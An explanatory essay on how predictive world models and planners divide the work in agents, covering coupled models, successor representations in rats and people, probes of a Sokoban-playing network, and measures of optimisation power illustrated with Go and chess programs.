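*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of predictive model. A model of the environment predicts the observations that would follow any sequence of actions. A model of the agent predicts the actions that would follow any sequence of observations. A joint, or *coupled*, model predicts the actions and observations that will occur when this agent interacts with this environment.

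Baltieri and colleagues compare the models by the number of states each one needs. Two histories count as the same state if they lead to exactly the same predictions. Their example has a hidden variable with two values, which we can picture as a coin under a cup. The agent can shake the cup, which makes heads and tails equally likely, or hold it still. After either action, an unreliable camera reports which side is up. Their example allows any error rate below one half, but suppose the camera is right 80 percent of the time.

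After a shake and a reading of heads, the coin has a 0.8 chance of showing heads. Each further reading of heads while the cup stays still multiplies the odds by four, so the chance rises to 0.941, then 0.985, then 0.996. The chance that the *next* reading will be heads also rises each time, from 0.68 to 0.765 to 0.791. An agent could hold the cup still for any length of time, and every extra reading of heads leads to a slightly different forecast, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

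Now connect this environment to a simple controller. It shakes the cup, then holds it still for one reading. If that reading is heads, it holds the cup for one more reading, then shakes again. If the reading is tails, it shakes again immediately. The coupled system has only five states:

- about to shake, when the coin's current position makes no difference to anything later;
- about to hold for the first time, with a 0.8 chance of heads;
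- about to hold for the first time, with a 0.2 chance of heads;
- about to hold for the second time, after two readings of heads, with a 0.941 chance of heads;
- about to hold for the second time, after tails and then heads, with a 0.5 chance of heads.

The model of the agent is even smaller. It has three states, because the controller's next action depends only on whether it is about to shake, hold for the first time or hold for the second time.

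The coupled model predicts everything that will happen with this controller as well as any model could. But it can't predict what would happen if the agent held the cup still for ten readings, because this controller never does that. Baltieri and colleagues make this limit explicit by deriving a *support-restricted* model of the environment from the coupled one. The restricted model predicts the results of actions the agent might take and returns a special failure symbol for all others. In the example, it has five ordinary states and a sixth that it enters after a failure and never leaves. They prove that the coupled model always determines this restricted model.

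An engineer can build a coupled model from records of the agent's behaviour without knowing the plan. But the plan is part of what the model predicts. If the controller changes so that it shakes the cup every time, the correct coupled model has only one state, even though the coin and the camera have not changed. An engineer who replaces the planner can therefore keep a model of the environment but has to rebuild a coupled model.

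Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's past behaviour may describe the coupled process rather than the full environment. A researcher who finds a good predictor inside a trained network should therefore ask which of the three things it predicts. A neural network also has no built-in failure symbol, so it returns some number even for an action that never occurred in its training data.

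### Asking for a high score

A coupled model's policy-conditioned predictions can seem to offer a shortcut to planning, because the user specifies a good result and the model fills in the actions that usually go with it. Decision Transformer (2021) works this way. According to Zhu, the network predicts each action from past observations, past actions and a desired *return-to-go*, the total reward still to come. It trains on records of past behaviour, labelled with the rewards that actually followed. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high return.

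Luck can make this go wrong. Suppose one action, the gamble, pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another action always pays 20. A thousand records, split evenly between the two, would typically look like this:

| | Paid 100 | Paid 20 | Paid 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Safe action | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If a model has learned these records perfectly and the user requests a return of 100, it will choose the gamble every time, because all 50 records with a return of 100 were gambles. The gamble's expected return is 10. If the user requests 20 instead, the model will always choose the safe action, which returns 20, twice what the gamble returns on average.

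Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from:

P(action | return) = P(return | action) × P(action) / P(return).

The left side is the proportion of records with this return in which the agent took the action. It doesn't measure how good the action is on average. The records with a return of 100 are the ones in which the agent gambled and won. A new agent can copy the gamble but can't control whether it wins. If the gamble always returned 100, asking for a return of 100 would select the right action. Asking for a high return is therefore much safer when chance has little effect on the outcome.

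A planner can get the predictions it needs from the records by calculating how often each outcome follows a given action. Of the 500 gambles, 50 paid 100, so the gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and a planner that compares this with 20 chooses the safe action. Baltieri and colleagues obtain their support-restricted model in the same way, dividing the joint probability of an action and an observation by the probability of the action. For a single choice like this, a coupled model can correctly predict the results of any action the agent sometimes takes, as long as the model has the same information the agent had.

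If the model lacks some of that information, even the division gives the wrong answer. Suppose grey and clear mornings are equally common, the commuter takes the umbrella only on grey ones, and a model trained on the commuter's records has no information about the sky. In the records, mornings with the umbrella are worth 6 on average and mornings without it are worth 9, so a planner using this model will always leave the umbrella at home. The average value then falls from 7.5 to 7, because leaving the umbrella on a grey morning is worth only 5. Leaving it looked better in the records because the commuter did so only when rain was unlikely.

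Adding the colour of the sky to the records removes this confusion, but it reveals the gap that the failure symbol marks. The commuter always takes the umbrella on grey mornings, so the records don't show what happens without it. Someone has to try leaving it at home on a grey morning, or supply separate knowledge about rain and umbrellas.

Longer plans cause another problem, because the return after an action also depends on what the agent did next. Suppose many visitors to the town with two cafés stayed for two days. Some tried the new café on the first day, but everyone ate at the old one on the second, however good the first lunch was. In their records, trying the new café has an average return of 4 + 5 = 9, against 10 for eating at the old one twice. A planner relying on these returns will never try the new café, although trying it is worth 11 to a visitor who goes back if the lunch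 is good.

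## How can one tell whether a trained system keeps the two roles in separate parts?

The *replacement test* changes either a system's knowledge of the world or its goal, and leaves the other alone. If the system keeps the two apart, its choices should shift exactly as we would predict from that change. For example, when the commuter stopped minding wet clothes so much, someone edited one utility in the spreadsheet, and the advice for grey mornings flipped.

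If a commuter's taste and forecast are separate, one who comes to mind the rain less should start leaving the umbrella at home on grey mornings but still accept the same bets on the weather. One who learns that grey mornings have become drier should change both the umbrella habit and the bets. If a change in taste also alters the bets, the taste and the forecast aren't separate.

One can edit a spreadsheet directly, but nobody knows in advance where to make the edit in a rat, a person or a trained network, so researchers use two other methods. The first is to let the agent learn that a single thing has changed and then offer it a familiar choice. The agent must not practise that choice in between, because even a commuter who only follows a note will correct the note after getting soaked a few times. The second is to search inside the system for something that represents the fact or the goal,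 alter it, and watch what the system does.

### Rats in mazes

Psychologists have run tests of the first kind on rats for about a century. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes the classic experiments of Blodgett and Edward Tolman. Rats explored a maze of T-junctions with no food in it. They kept going into dead ends about as often as before, so they seemed to be learning nothing. After 3 to 11 days, the experimenters put food in the goal box. From then on, these rats had a significant advantage over rats that had found food there from their first visit.

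Psychologists call this *latent learning*. Tolman concluded that the rats had formed a map of the maze before the experimenters gave them a goal.

Later experiments suggest that the map favours some goals over others. Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze until they reached the spot where food would later appear, and removed others after the same length of time, wherever they were. The first group later learned faster than the second, which learned faster than rats that hadn't explored at all. Sutherland and Linggard trained rats to swim to a platform hidden under water. Rats that had first sat on a platform in the wrong place took longer to find the right one than rats that had practised in a different room, but quickly overtook them after learning where it was. Their earlier experience seems to have taught them both the layout of the room and a place to head for.

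While latent learning adds a goal to existing knowledge, *outcome devaluation* changes a goal the animal already has. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the pellets unpleasant, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats them. When the lever returns, it delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from the results of pressing. If the rat now presses less, it has combined its knowledge that the lever produces pellets with its new dislike of them. If it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit, which works much like the commuter's note. Long training makes habits more likely, so the same rat can pass the test in its first week and fail it later.

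A rat that passes may still lack a full model of its world. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) point out in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* that an agent can pass by storing something that requires far fewer resources.

### A forecast with a route built in

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between a model-based agent's record of single steps and a model-free agent's stored values. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state later on. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as

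M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γ^t × I(s_t = s′) | s_0 = s ],

where the agent starts in state s, follows its usual policy and is in state s_t after t steps. I is 1 if that state is s′ and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight. If each state s′ carries a reward R(s′), the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′),

with the sum running over all the states.

Suppose γ is 0.9. State 1 leads to state 3, which leads to state 5 and a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4, which leads to state 6 and a reward of 1. The agent reaches state 5 from state 1 in two steps, so M(1, 5) is 0.9² = 0.81 and state 1 has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. State 2 has a value of 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

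Now someone swaps the rewards, and the agent learns this on trips that start from states 3 and 4. It updates R but not M. The values of states 1 and 2 immediately change to the correct 0.81 and 8.1, although the agent hasn't returned to either state.

Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same but the routes are swapped, so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The agent again learns this by starting from states 3 and 4. It corrects its forecasts for those two states, and the value of state 3 falls from 9 to 0.9. But M(1, 5) is still 0.81, because the agent hasn't travelled from state 1 since the change. The values of states 1 and 2 stay at 8.1 and 0.81, so the agent wrongly picks state 1. If it then makes one trip from each of these two states, with a learning rate of one half, every stored figure it updates moves halfway to its new estimate, and both values come to about 4.5.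 A second trip from each puts them in the right order, at about 2.6 and 6.3.

This agent can get values wrong even when only the rewards change. Suppose state 3 also has a side exit to state 7, which has always been empty, so the agent never goes there. Someone puts a reward of 100 in state 7, and the agent finds it on a trip that starts at state 3. State 1 should now be worth 0.81 × 100 = 81. But M(1, 7) is 0, because the agent's usual policy never led from state 1 to state 7, so the agent still values state 1 at 8.1. Researchers call this *policy revaluation*, because the agent has to change its later choices before it can value its first step correctly.

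The table compares the three kinds of agent. Each pair of numbers gives the values of states 1 and 2 before the agent has returned to either.

| | Full one-step model (correct) | Successor representation | Stored values only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any change | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| Rewards swapped | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| Routes swapped | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
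| Reward of 100 in state 7 | 81 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |

The successor representation stores rewards in a separate list, so one can replace the goal. But its matrix M combines how the world works with what the agent usually does, as a coupled model does. Replacing the goal therefore gives the right answer only if the new goal doesn't require different choices later. The two roles can be more or less separable, and how separable they appear depends on which change one tries.

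Some versions require even less computation. Musial and colleagues describe someone who usually drives home from work but sometimes takes the subway to a bar. With a full successor representation, this person's forecast from the office covers the car, home, the subway and the bar. A *reduced* one covers only the bar, because that is where the rewards have been. With the reduced version, the person can respond if the bar gets better or worse, but not if something worth having turns up at home. Past goals determine which predictions the person keeps, much as MuZero's training determines what its hidden state must contain.

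The dependence on past behaviour may also explain how the rats behaved. Menezes and colleagues simulated agents that learned a successor representation with a neural network, giving them 50 trials in an empty maze followed by 50 with a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploration had ended at the future goal learned faster than agents that had explored at random, explored towards the wrong place or not explored at all. This shows that a successor representation can produce the pattern, though other kinds of memory might too. However, the program repeatedly replayed the experience of staying at the goal, to imitate the time that real rats spent shut in the goal box, and this could by itself have given these agents an advantage.

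### Changing one thing at a time for people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran almost exactly this comparison on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures, each sequence ending in a reward, and rated which starting picture led to more reward. They then watched the sequences again from the second picture onwards. The rewards had swapped places in eight of the games, the routes to the rewards had swapped in another eight, and nothing had changed in the other four. Finally, participants rated the starting pictures again without having seen them since the first rating.

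A participant with a full model should revise the ratings equally well whether the rewards or the routes were swapped, and a participant with stored values should not revise them in either case. The participants revised their ratings in both cases, but significantly more when the rewards had changed. They also took longer to answer after a change of route, perhaps because they sometimes had to work the answer out step by step.

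People might do better after reward changes because they learn about rewards faster than about routes, which would explain the difference without a successor representation. The second experiment tested this with a game in which participants moved through the rooms of a castle. Of 115 recruits, 88 learned every version of the game well enough to be included. Momennejad and colleagues added a condition like the side exit to state 7, in which a large new reward changed which later choice was best. Slow learning about routes couldn't cause poor choices here because only a reward had changed, yet people did about as badly as after a change of route. The odds that a participant switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary change in rewards as after a change of route, and about 1.9 times as high as in the new condition.

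A pure successor representation would produce no switching in the two harder conditions, but many participants did switch. Momennejad and colleagues therefore conclude that people combine a successor representation with some step-by-step planning. On this account, people can replace their goals fairly freely but their knowledge of routes less freely, so how separate the two parts are is a matter of degree.

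Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, note that there is much evidence that people use successor representations, but researchers have not found out how people acquire them. Musial and colleagues tested 520 people, half of them heavy drinkers, on a longer version of the castle game. Some played in a virtual apartment with hidden cash, and others in a virtual bar where the reward was glasses of their favourite drink. Stored values, a standard full model and a mixture of the two all failed to explain the results. A full model that learns faster about rewards than about routes could still explain them, although the castle experiment seemed to have ruled this out.

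Musial and colleagues think it more likely that people use a successor representation that assumes random choices rather than their own usual policy. This forecast gives at least some weight to places they normally avoid, so M(1, 7) in the example would be above zero.

Their simulations also show how much such tests depend on details. In their game, an agent with an ordinary successor representation showed the expected pattern only if it discounted the future heavily. If it discounted lightly, it failed after every kind of change, including the reward swaps that it should handle easily. An observer who saw only those failures would wrongly conclude that it kept no separate list of rewards.

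Musial and colleagues expected heavy drinkers to rely more on the successor representation, especially in the bar, but found no difference between the groups. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely on it less and on stored values more, so similar people may keep goals and knowledge more separate in one setting than in another.

### A network that plans where to push boxes

Researchers can look inside a neural network far more easily than inside a person. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed search for planning in a network trained without an explicit model of its environment. The agent it studies plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Good play therefore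 seems to require looking ahead.

The agent is a three-layer *DRC*, a type of recurrent network that makes several rounds of calculation before each move, in this case three. Its designers gave it no model of Sokoban and no search procedure, and it learned from 250 million steps of play. Earlier work gave reasons to suspect that such agents plan. They beat MuZero at Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that they solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

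Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does. They looked for two pieces of information about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be one of the four directions or "never".

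Bush and colleagues looked for this information with *linear probes*. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies some of the numbers inside a network by weights and adds the results to get a score. The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each layer, so a probe with five answers needs only 160 weights. They trained their probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted the agent's later movements far better than similar probes given only the board.

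When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Early in a game the routes were incomplete. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. Sometimes a route headed for one target and then switched to another. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of calculation, the arrows predicted what it did afterwards more accurately.

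Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. Each probe's weights for an answer, such as "never" or "down", form a list of 32 numbers. Adding that list to the network's numbers for a square should make the network represent that answer there. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The routes were for the agent to walk in half the puzzles and for it to push a box along in the other half. The table gives the success rates in percent over 200 puzzles of each kind, beside the rates for lists of random numbers of similar size.

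| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same, with random numbers | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same, with random numbers | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. This is probably because each puzzle has only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. The box puzzles in layer 3 are the most convincing case, because random numbers almost never worked there and the probe's numbers worked four times in five.

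Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies that benefited from extra time to compute were mostly the ones whose plans the probes could read well. The network seems to have acquired its plans and its ability to improve them at about the same stage.

### Did prediction and selection come apart?

The experiments are good evidence that the network plans. They don't show that it has a separate predictor and planner, because the probes read the agent's own future behaviour. An arrow pointing up from a box is both a forecast that the box will move up and part of a plan to push it there. In the terms of Baltieri and colleagues, this is information about the joint behaviour of agent and environment rather than about what would follow from any action the agent might take.

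The edits have the same ambiguity. Adding "never" to a square might change a belief by making the short route seem blocked, a goal by making it seem undesirable, or a plan by cancelling a decision to take it. The agent would take the long route in all three cases. Crossing out "take" on the commuter's note is ambiguous in the same way. Unlike the note, the network works out a new route around the change, but we can't tell from its detour which kind of change it was.

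A sharper test would compare two edits that should affect behavior differently. Suppose researchers could make the network represent a wall on an empty square without changing its input. The agent should then stop walking or pushing boxes through that square, wherever the boxes are going. If they instead made the network represent a target as plain floor, the agent should stop leaving boxes there but still walk and push boxes across it when that is the shortest route. If both edits had exactly these effects, the network would be representing the board's layout separately from the agent's goal.

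Even that would test only part of the agent's knowledge. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent revising its plan when walls appear or disappear during a game, but the walls are part of the current state, which the agent sees. The rule that a push moves a box by one square is the same in every game, and so is the goal of getting boxes onto targets. Because neither ever changed, training gave the network no reason to store them separately. To find out whether it did so anyway, someone would have to change one of them, for instance by making boxes slide until they hit something.

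The same difficulty arises in the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe could recover the best move two turns ahead 92 percent of the time. Altering the network's internal numbers for the squares involved in later moves also disrupted its choice of the current move. Bush and colleagues note that this is evidence of looking ahead, not of a wider ability to plan. Prediction and selection also seem hard to separate here, because the best move two turns ahead depends on the opponent's reply, and the network can predict a good reply only by doing some of the work of choosing it.

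In language models the two roles overlap even more. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares rhymes before writing a line. After a line of verse that ends in "grab it", the model already represents "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line before it starts writing that line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This also looks like planning, because the later word influences the words that lead up to it. But when a model writes by predicting text, its forecast of how the line will end is also its choice of how to end it, so suppressing "rabbit" removes both.

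Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose a behavioural test for language models that act through tools such as web searches and programs. The tester inserts different kinds of error into a tool's replies and checks whether the model adapts its strategy to each one. Repeating the same request counts as model-free behaviour, and switching to a suitable alternative counts as model-based. They haven't run the test yet, and it seems likely to classify too much behaviour as model-based. For example, a fixed habit of trying another tool after a permission error would count as model-based, although it involves no foresight.

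### What a probe might add

In all this work, a probe may supply the structure it appears to find. Suppose the commuter's network only measures how grey the photograph is. A flexible enough probe, trained on weather records, could learn to turn greyness into a chance of rain, and would then produce accurate forecasts even though the network contains none. Richens and colleagues argue that, in interpretability generally, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together, because researchers choose what to probe for and train the probe with the right answers.

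Bush and colleagues used a probe with 160 weights, which is too small to learn to play Sokoban. Probes that saw only the board did much worse, so the network's calculations must have made the information easier to read. Still, a network that combines information from neighbouring squares may help a probe somewhat even if the network has learned nothing. One way to measure this would be to train the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights.

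A network can also contain information it doesn't use. One trained on photographs of the sky might record whether there are birds in the picture, and a probe could easily find this, even if the birds make no difference to the network's advice. Researchers therefore alter the information they find. If this changes the network's behaviour in the expected way, the network was probably using the information.

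Richens and colleagues raise a subtler objection to this step. A researcher who alters a supposed world model expects the agent to behave sensibly in the world the altered model describes. But Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that behaves sensibly under a wide enough range of changes must already have a causal model of its world. So anyone who assumes sensible behaviour in order to show that the agent has a world model risks assuming the conclusion.

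The objection is a good reason not to assume that the two roles are in separate parts, but it has less force if the researcher measures whether they are. Before their experiment, Bush and colleagues didn't know how often the agent would take the long route, and their edits might have done no better than random numbers. Researchers again risk circular reasoning if they try many edits, keep those that produce sensible behaviour and call only these changes to the agent's beliefs. They can guard against this by predicting beforehand how each edit should affect several different choices, including those it should leave unchanged.

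A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. In layer 1, the edits to the box's route failed about 44 percent of the time. The numbers that Bush and colleagues added may have been too small to have much effect there, or later layers may have recomputed the short route and undone the edit. In either case, the network could still have a separable part that a better edit would reach. But it may instead store the box's route in a form that can't be changed one square at a time, so that no edit of this kind would be enough.

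## Does the optimisation power lie in the predictor or in the planner?

Systems like MuZero combine a predictive network with a search. People often say the predictor contributes more, because a good network takes a great deal of training while a search can be a few lines of code. Checking this requires a measure of what the two achieve together. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

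### Counting in bits

Take a set of possible outcomes and rank them from best to worst. Once a system has acted, count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached, and divide by the size of the set. The system's *optimisation power* is

−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached),

measured in bits. If only one outcome in a million is as good, the score is about 20 bits. Yudkowsky adds that someone who knows the likely consequences of each plan can score plans instead of outcomes, by how few plans have an expected utility as high.

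The score depends on the set of outcomes and their ranking as well as on the system. If we double the set by adding outcomes worse than all the others, the score of every original outcome rises by one bit. If we reverse the ranking, the best outcome becomes the worst and scores zero. An agent that expertly pursues the opposite of what its owner wants therefore scores very high by its own ranking and very low by the owner's.

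Yudkowsky also allows some outcomes to count for more than others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) weights them by a default distribution, such as the chance of each outcome if the agent does nothing. Suppose a gardener waters a bed of tomatoes on a day with a 90 percent chance of rain. The gardener scores 1 bit if "watered" and "dry" count equally, but only 0.15 bits if each is weighted by its chance of happening without the gardener.

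Some of Yudkowsky's readers complained that the measure ignores how many attempts a system needs. A system that checks a million options to find the best one scores the same as a system that picks it immediately.

### A choice among 1,024 plans

Suppose a delivery company has 1,024 possible schedules, no two equally good. A predictor estimates the value of each schedule, and a planner considers some of them and picks the one with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. The table gives the median result in bits for three predictors and three planners.

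| | Considers one plan | Considers 32 random plans | Considers all 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useless predictor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coarse predictor | 1 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Perfect predictor | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |

The useless predictor assigns values at random, so even an exhaustive search ends in a random pick. Half of all random picks land in the better half of the schedules, so the median optimisation power is 1 bit. A perfect predictor does no better if the planner considers only one schedule, because the planner has no alternative to compare it with.

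With a perfect predictor and 32 random schedules, the chance that none of them is in the best fraction x of the set is (1 − x)^32. That chance is one half when x is about 0.021, or roughly the best 22 schedules, which gives 5.5 bits. The coarse predictor sorts the schedules correctly into 32 bands of 32 but can't distinguish schedules in the same band. An exhaustive search with this predictor therefore picks a random schedule from the top band, for a median of 6 bits.

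How we divide the credit for the 10 bits depends on which role we add first. A random pick scores 1 bit. Adding a perfect predictor changes nothing, and then adding an exhaustive search raises the score to 10, so the planner seems to have contributed all nine extra bits. If we add the search first, the score doesn't change until we add the predictor, which then gets credit for all nine. Averaging over the two orders gives each role 4.5 bits, but this method splits the credit equally whenever a gain needs two things together, so the equal split is not evidence about this system in particular.

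A claim that most of the power is in the predictor is therefore incomplete until someone says what varies and what stays fixed. Even then, the answer can depend on the starting point. A company that has a coarse predictor and considers 32 schedules would gain about 0.2 bits from a perfect predictor and about 0.6 from an exhaustive search. Making both changes would add 4.6 bits, far more than the two separate gains combined.

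### Which role is scarcer

A more useful question is which role is worth improving, given what already exists. A company that has a perfect predictor but has used it only to write reports can raise its median from 1 bit to 5.5 with a short program that draws 32 schedules and compares their estimates. If a company has an exhaustive search but a useless predictor, it gains nothing from a faster search and needs a better predictor, which may take years to get.

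A strong language model joined to a simple loop is like the first company. The loop prompts the model for several plans and a forecast of each plan's result, then carries out the plan with the best forecast. Almost all of the money went into the model, and in that sense the predictor was the scarce part. But unless the model already compares plans internally, as the Sokoban network seems to, nothing selected plans by their consequences until someone added the loop. It is therefore reasonable to say both that the predictor was most of the cost and that the loop made most of the difference. The loop's low cost also matters for proposals to keep a predictor safe by leaving out the planner.

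The loop needs many more forecasts to find very rare plans by random sampling. With a perfect predictor, the best of n random plans reaches a median of about log₂(n) + 0.5 bits, so each extra bit takes twice as many forecasts. Reaching 20 bits in a much larger set of plans would take about 700,000 forecasts.

In practice, the model generates plans that are already fairly sensible, so the loop doesn't sample at random. If the model generated only schedules from the best 32, its first schedule would have a median of 6 bits before the loop had compared anything. A simple loop can then be enough, because the model we had labelled the predictor has done much of the selecting.

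### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that Yudkowsky's measure covers two different kinds of process. In *selection*, a process can try any option in a given set and get feedback on it, and only the final choice counts. An example is an algorithm that tests many settings for a neural network and keeps the best one. In *control*, a process takes a single path through the world, and every step counts. A heat-seeking missile has a control problem because it can't fly ten routes and keep the best. So does the visitor to the town with two cafés, because trying a café means eating that day's lunch there.

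The measure is easier to apply to selection, where the set of options is explicit. To score the missile, we have to choose which other flights to compare with its actual one, and the number of bits depends on that choice. We could compare it with all the flights that random fin movements could produce, or with a single flight with the fins fixed.

Classifying a particular case can be hard too. *On Goal-Models* (2026) treats a dancer's choice of which piece to learn as selection. A commenter replied that this is control, because the dancer has to choose before learning the piece, and that it would be closer to selection if she learned six dances and her coach picked the best.

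A controller may do no internal search. The boat's autopilot applies a fixed formula without comparing alternatives. It wouldn't count as an optimiser by the definition AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave on the podcast AXRP (2021). He and his co-authors reserve the word for systems that search internally through possible plans or actions according to some objective. Demski thinks this definition leaves out some powerful controllers. Plants, for example, achieve complicated goals without apparent internal search.

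Selection and control also occur inside each other. A chess program is a controller, because it plays one game and can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many possibilities. A search needs something like a controller to decide what to examine next, since every evaluation takes time.

Demski suggests scoring a controller that contains a search in two ways, once on its chosen option within its own world model and once on its success in the real world. In the delivery example, an exhaustive search with a useless predictor finds the schedule with the highest estimate out of 1,024. This is 10 bits of selection by its own estimates, but the median result in the world is 1 bit. With a perfect predictor, the result in the world is also 10 bits. The planner does the selecting, and the predictor determines how much of that selection leads to real-world success.

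### Search that happened earlier

Suppose the company runs the exhaustive search once and writes the winning schedule on a card. As with the commuter's note, following the card gives a good result (here, 10 bits) every morning until conditions change. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their optimisation once, while the machine had to optimise in every game.

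A card works for a choice that recurs exactly, but most games of Go or chess soon reach positions that nobody has seen before. To store a search for such games, engineers train a network on the search's results and rely on it to generalise. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, AlphaGo Zero, that does this repeatedly. It has a single network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search that looks ahead along many lines of play. The search favours moves that the network suggests, that have led to good estimates so far, or that it has rarely visited. The program then usually plays the move the search has visited most.

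Training makes the network's suggestions more like the search's choices. The improved network guides a stronger search, whose choices become the next training targets. In a three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulated lines of play for each move. A 40-day run with a larger network produced the final version.

Silver and colleagues then ran a tournament and rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four:

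| Program | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, the network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Its Elo rating is then 2,130 points below the full program's, which implies about one win in 200,000 games against it. But learning from earlier searches made the network alone nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

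This comparison varies the search and holds the network fixed. Silver and colleagues also did roughly the opposite, combining different networks with AlphaGo Zero's search at 5 seconds per move. A newer type of network added over 600 points. Merging the separate networks for moves and winning chances into one added about 600 more, although it slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction. Part of that second gain came from faster computation, which allowed more search in the same 5 seconds.

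### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess search a network can store. They used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. Computing these 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the highest-scoring one.

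This network reached a rating of 2,299 in a tournament between programs, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data reached 2,711. Memorisation can't explain this strength, because almost every new game includes positions that weren't in the training data. The network also reached 2,895 in fast online games against humans, a rating that Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

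The network sometimes failed to finish games it had already won. Stockfish's estimates assume good play afterwards, and the training data scored every forced win as 100 percent, so a move that wins in three looked as good as one that wins in five. The network doesn't remember its previous moves, so it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn and eventually draw or lose. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose when the top five moves all scored above 99 percent, so the online results include some help from a search program.

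They also rated two other programs with and without search. In the first column of the table, the network suggests a move directly. In the second, the program picks a move using only the network's estimates of who will win. In the last, the program also runs a search of 400 simulations.

| | Suggested move | Estimated chance of winning | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
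| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

These figures allow an attempt at dividing the credit. Starting from AlphaZero's estimates alone, adding search first gains 478 points, and then switching to Leela's network and search gains 388. In the other order, the switch gains 426 and the search 440. The order makes much less difference here than in the delivery example, where one role was missing completely. Even a program that uses only estimates of who will win compares the available moves, so it already has a predictor and a small planner, and the rest of the credit divides fairly cleanly. (The programs differ in other ways too, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between them.)

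A network that imitates a search may also not be ideal for playing without one. Leela's network learned to predict how often a search visits each move. Those predictions help a search choose which moves to examine, but a program that plays without searching needs the move most likely to win. The training games also came from a player that searched, and a weaker player gets into different positions. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by training Leela's network further on games it played without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, but its playing strength improved only slightly, if at all. Another version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest gains on tactics but lost about 260 Elo points.

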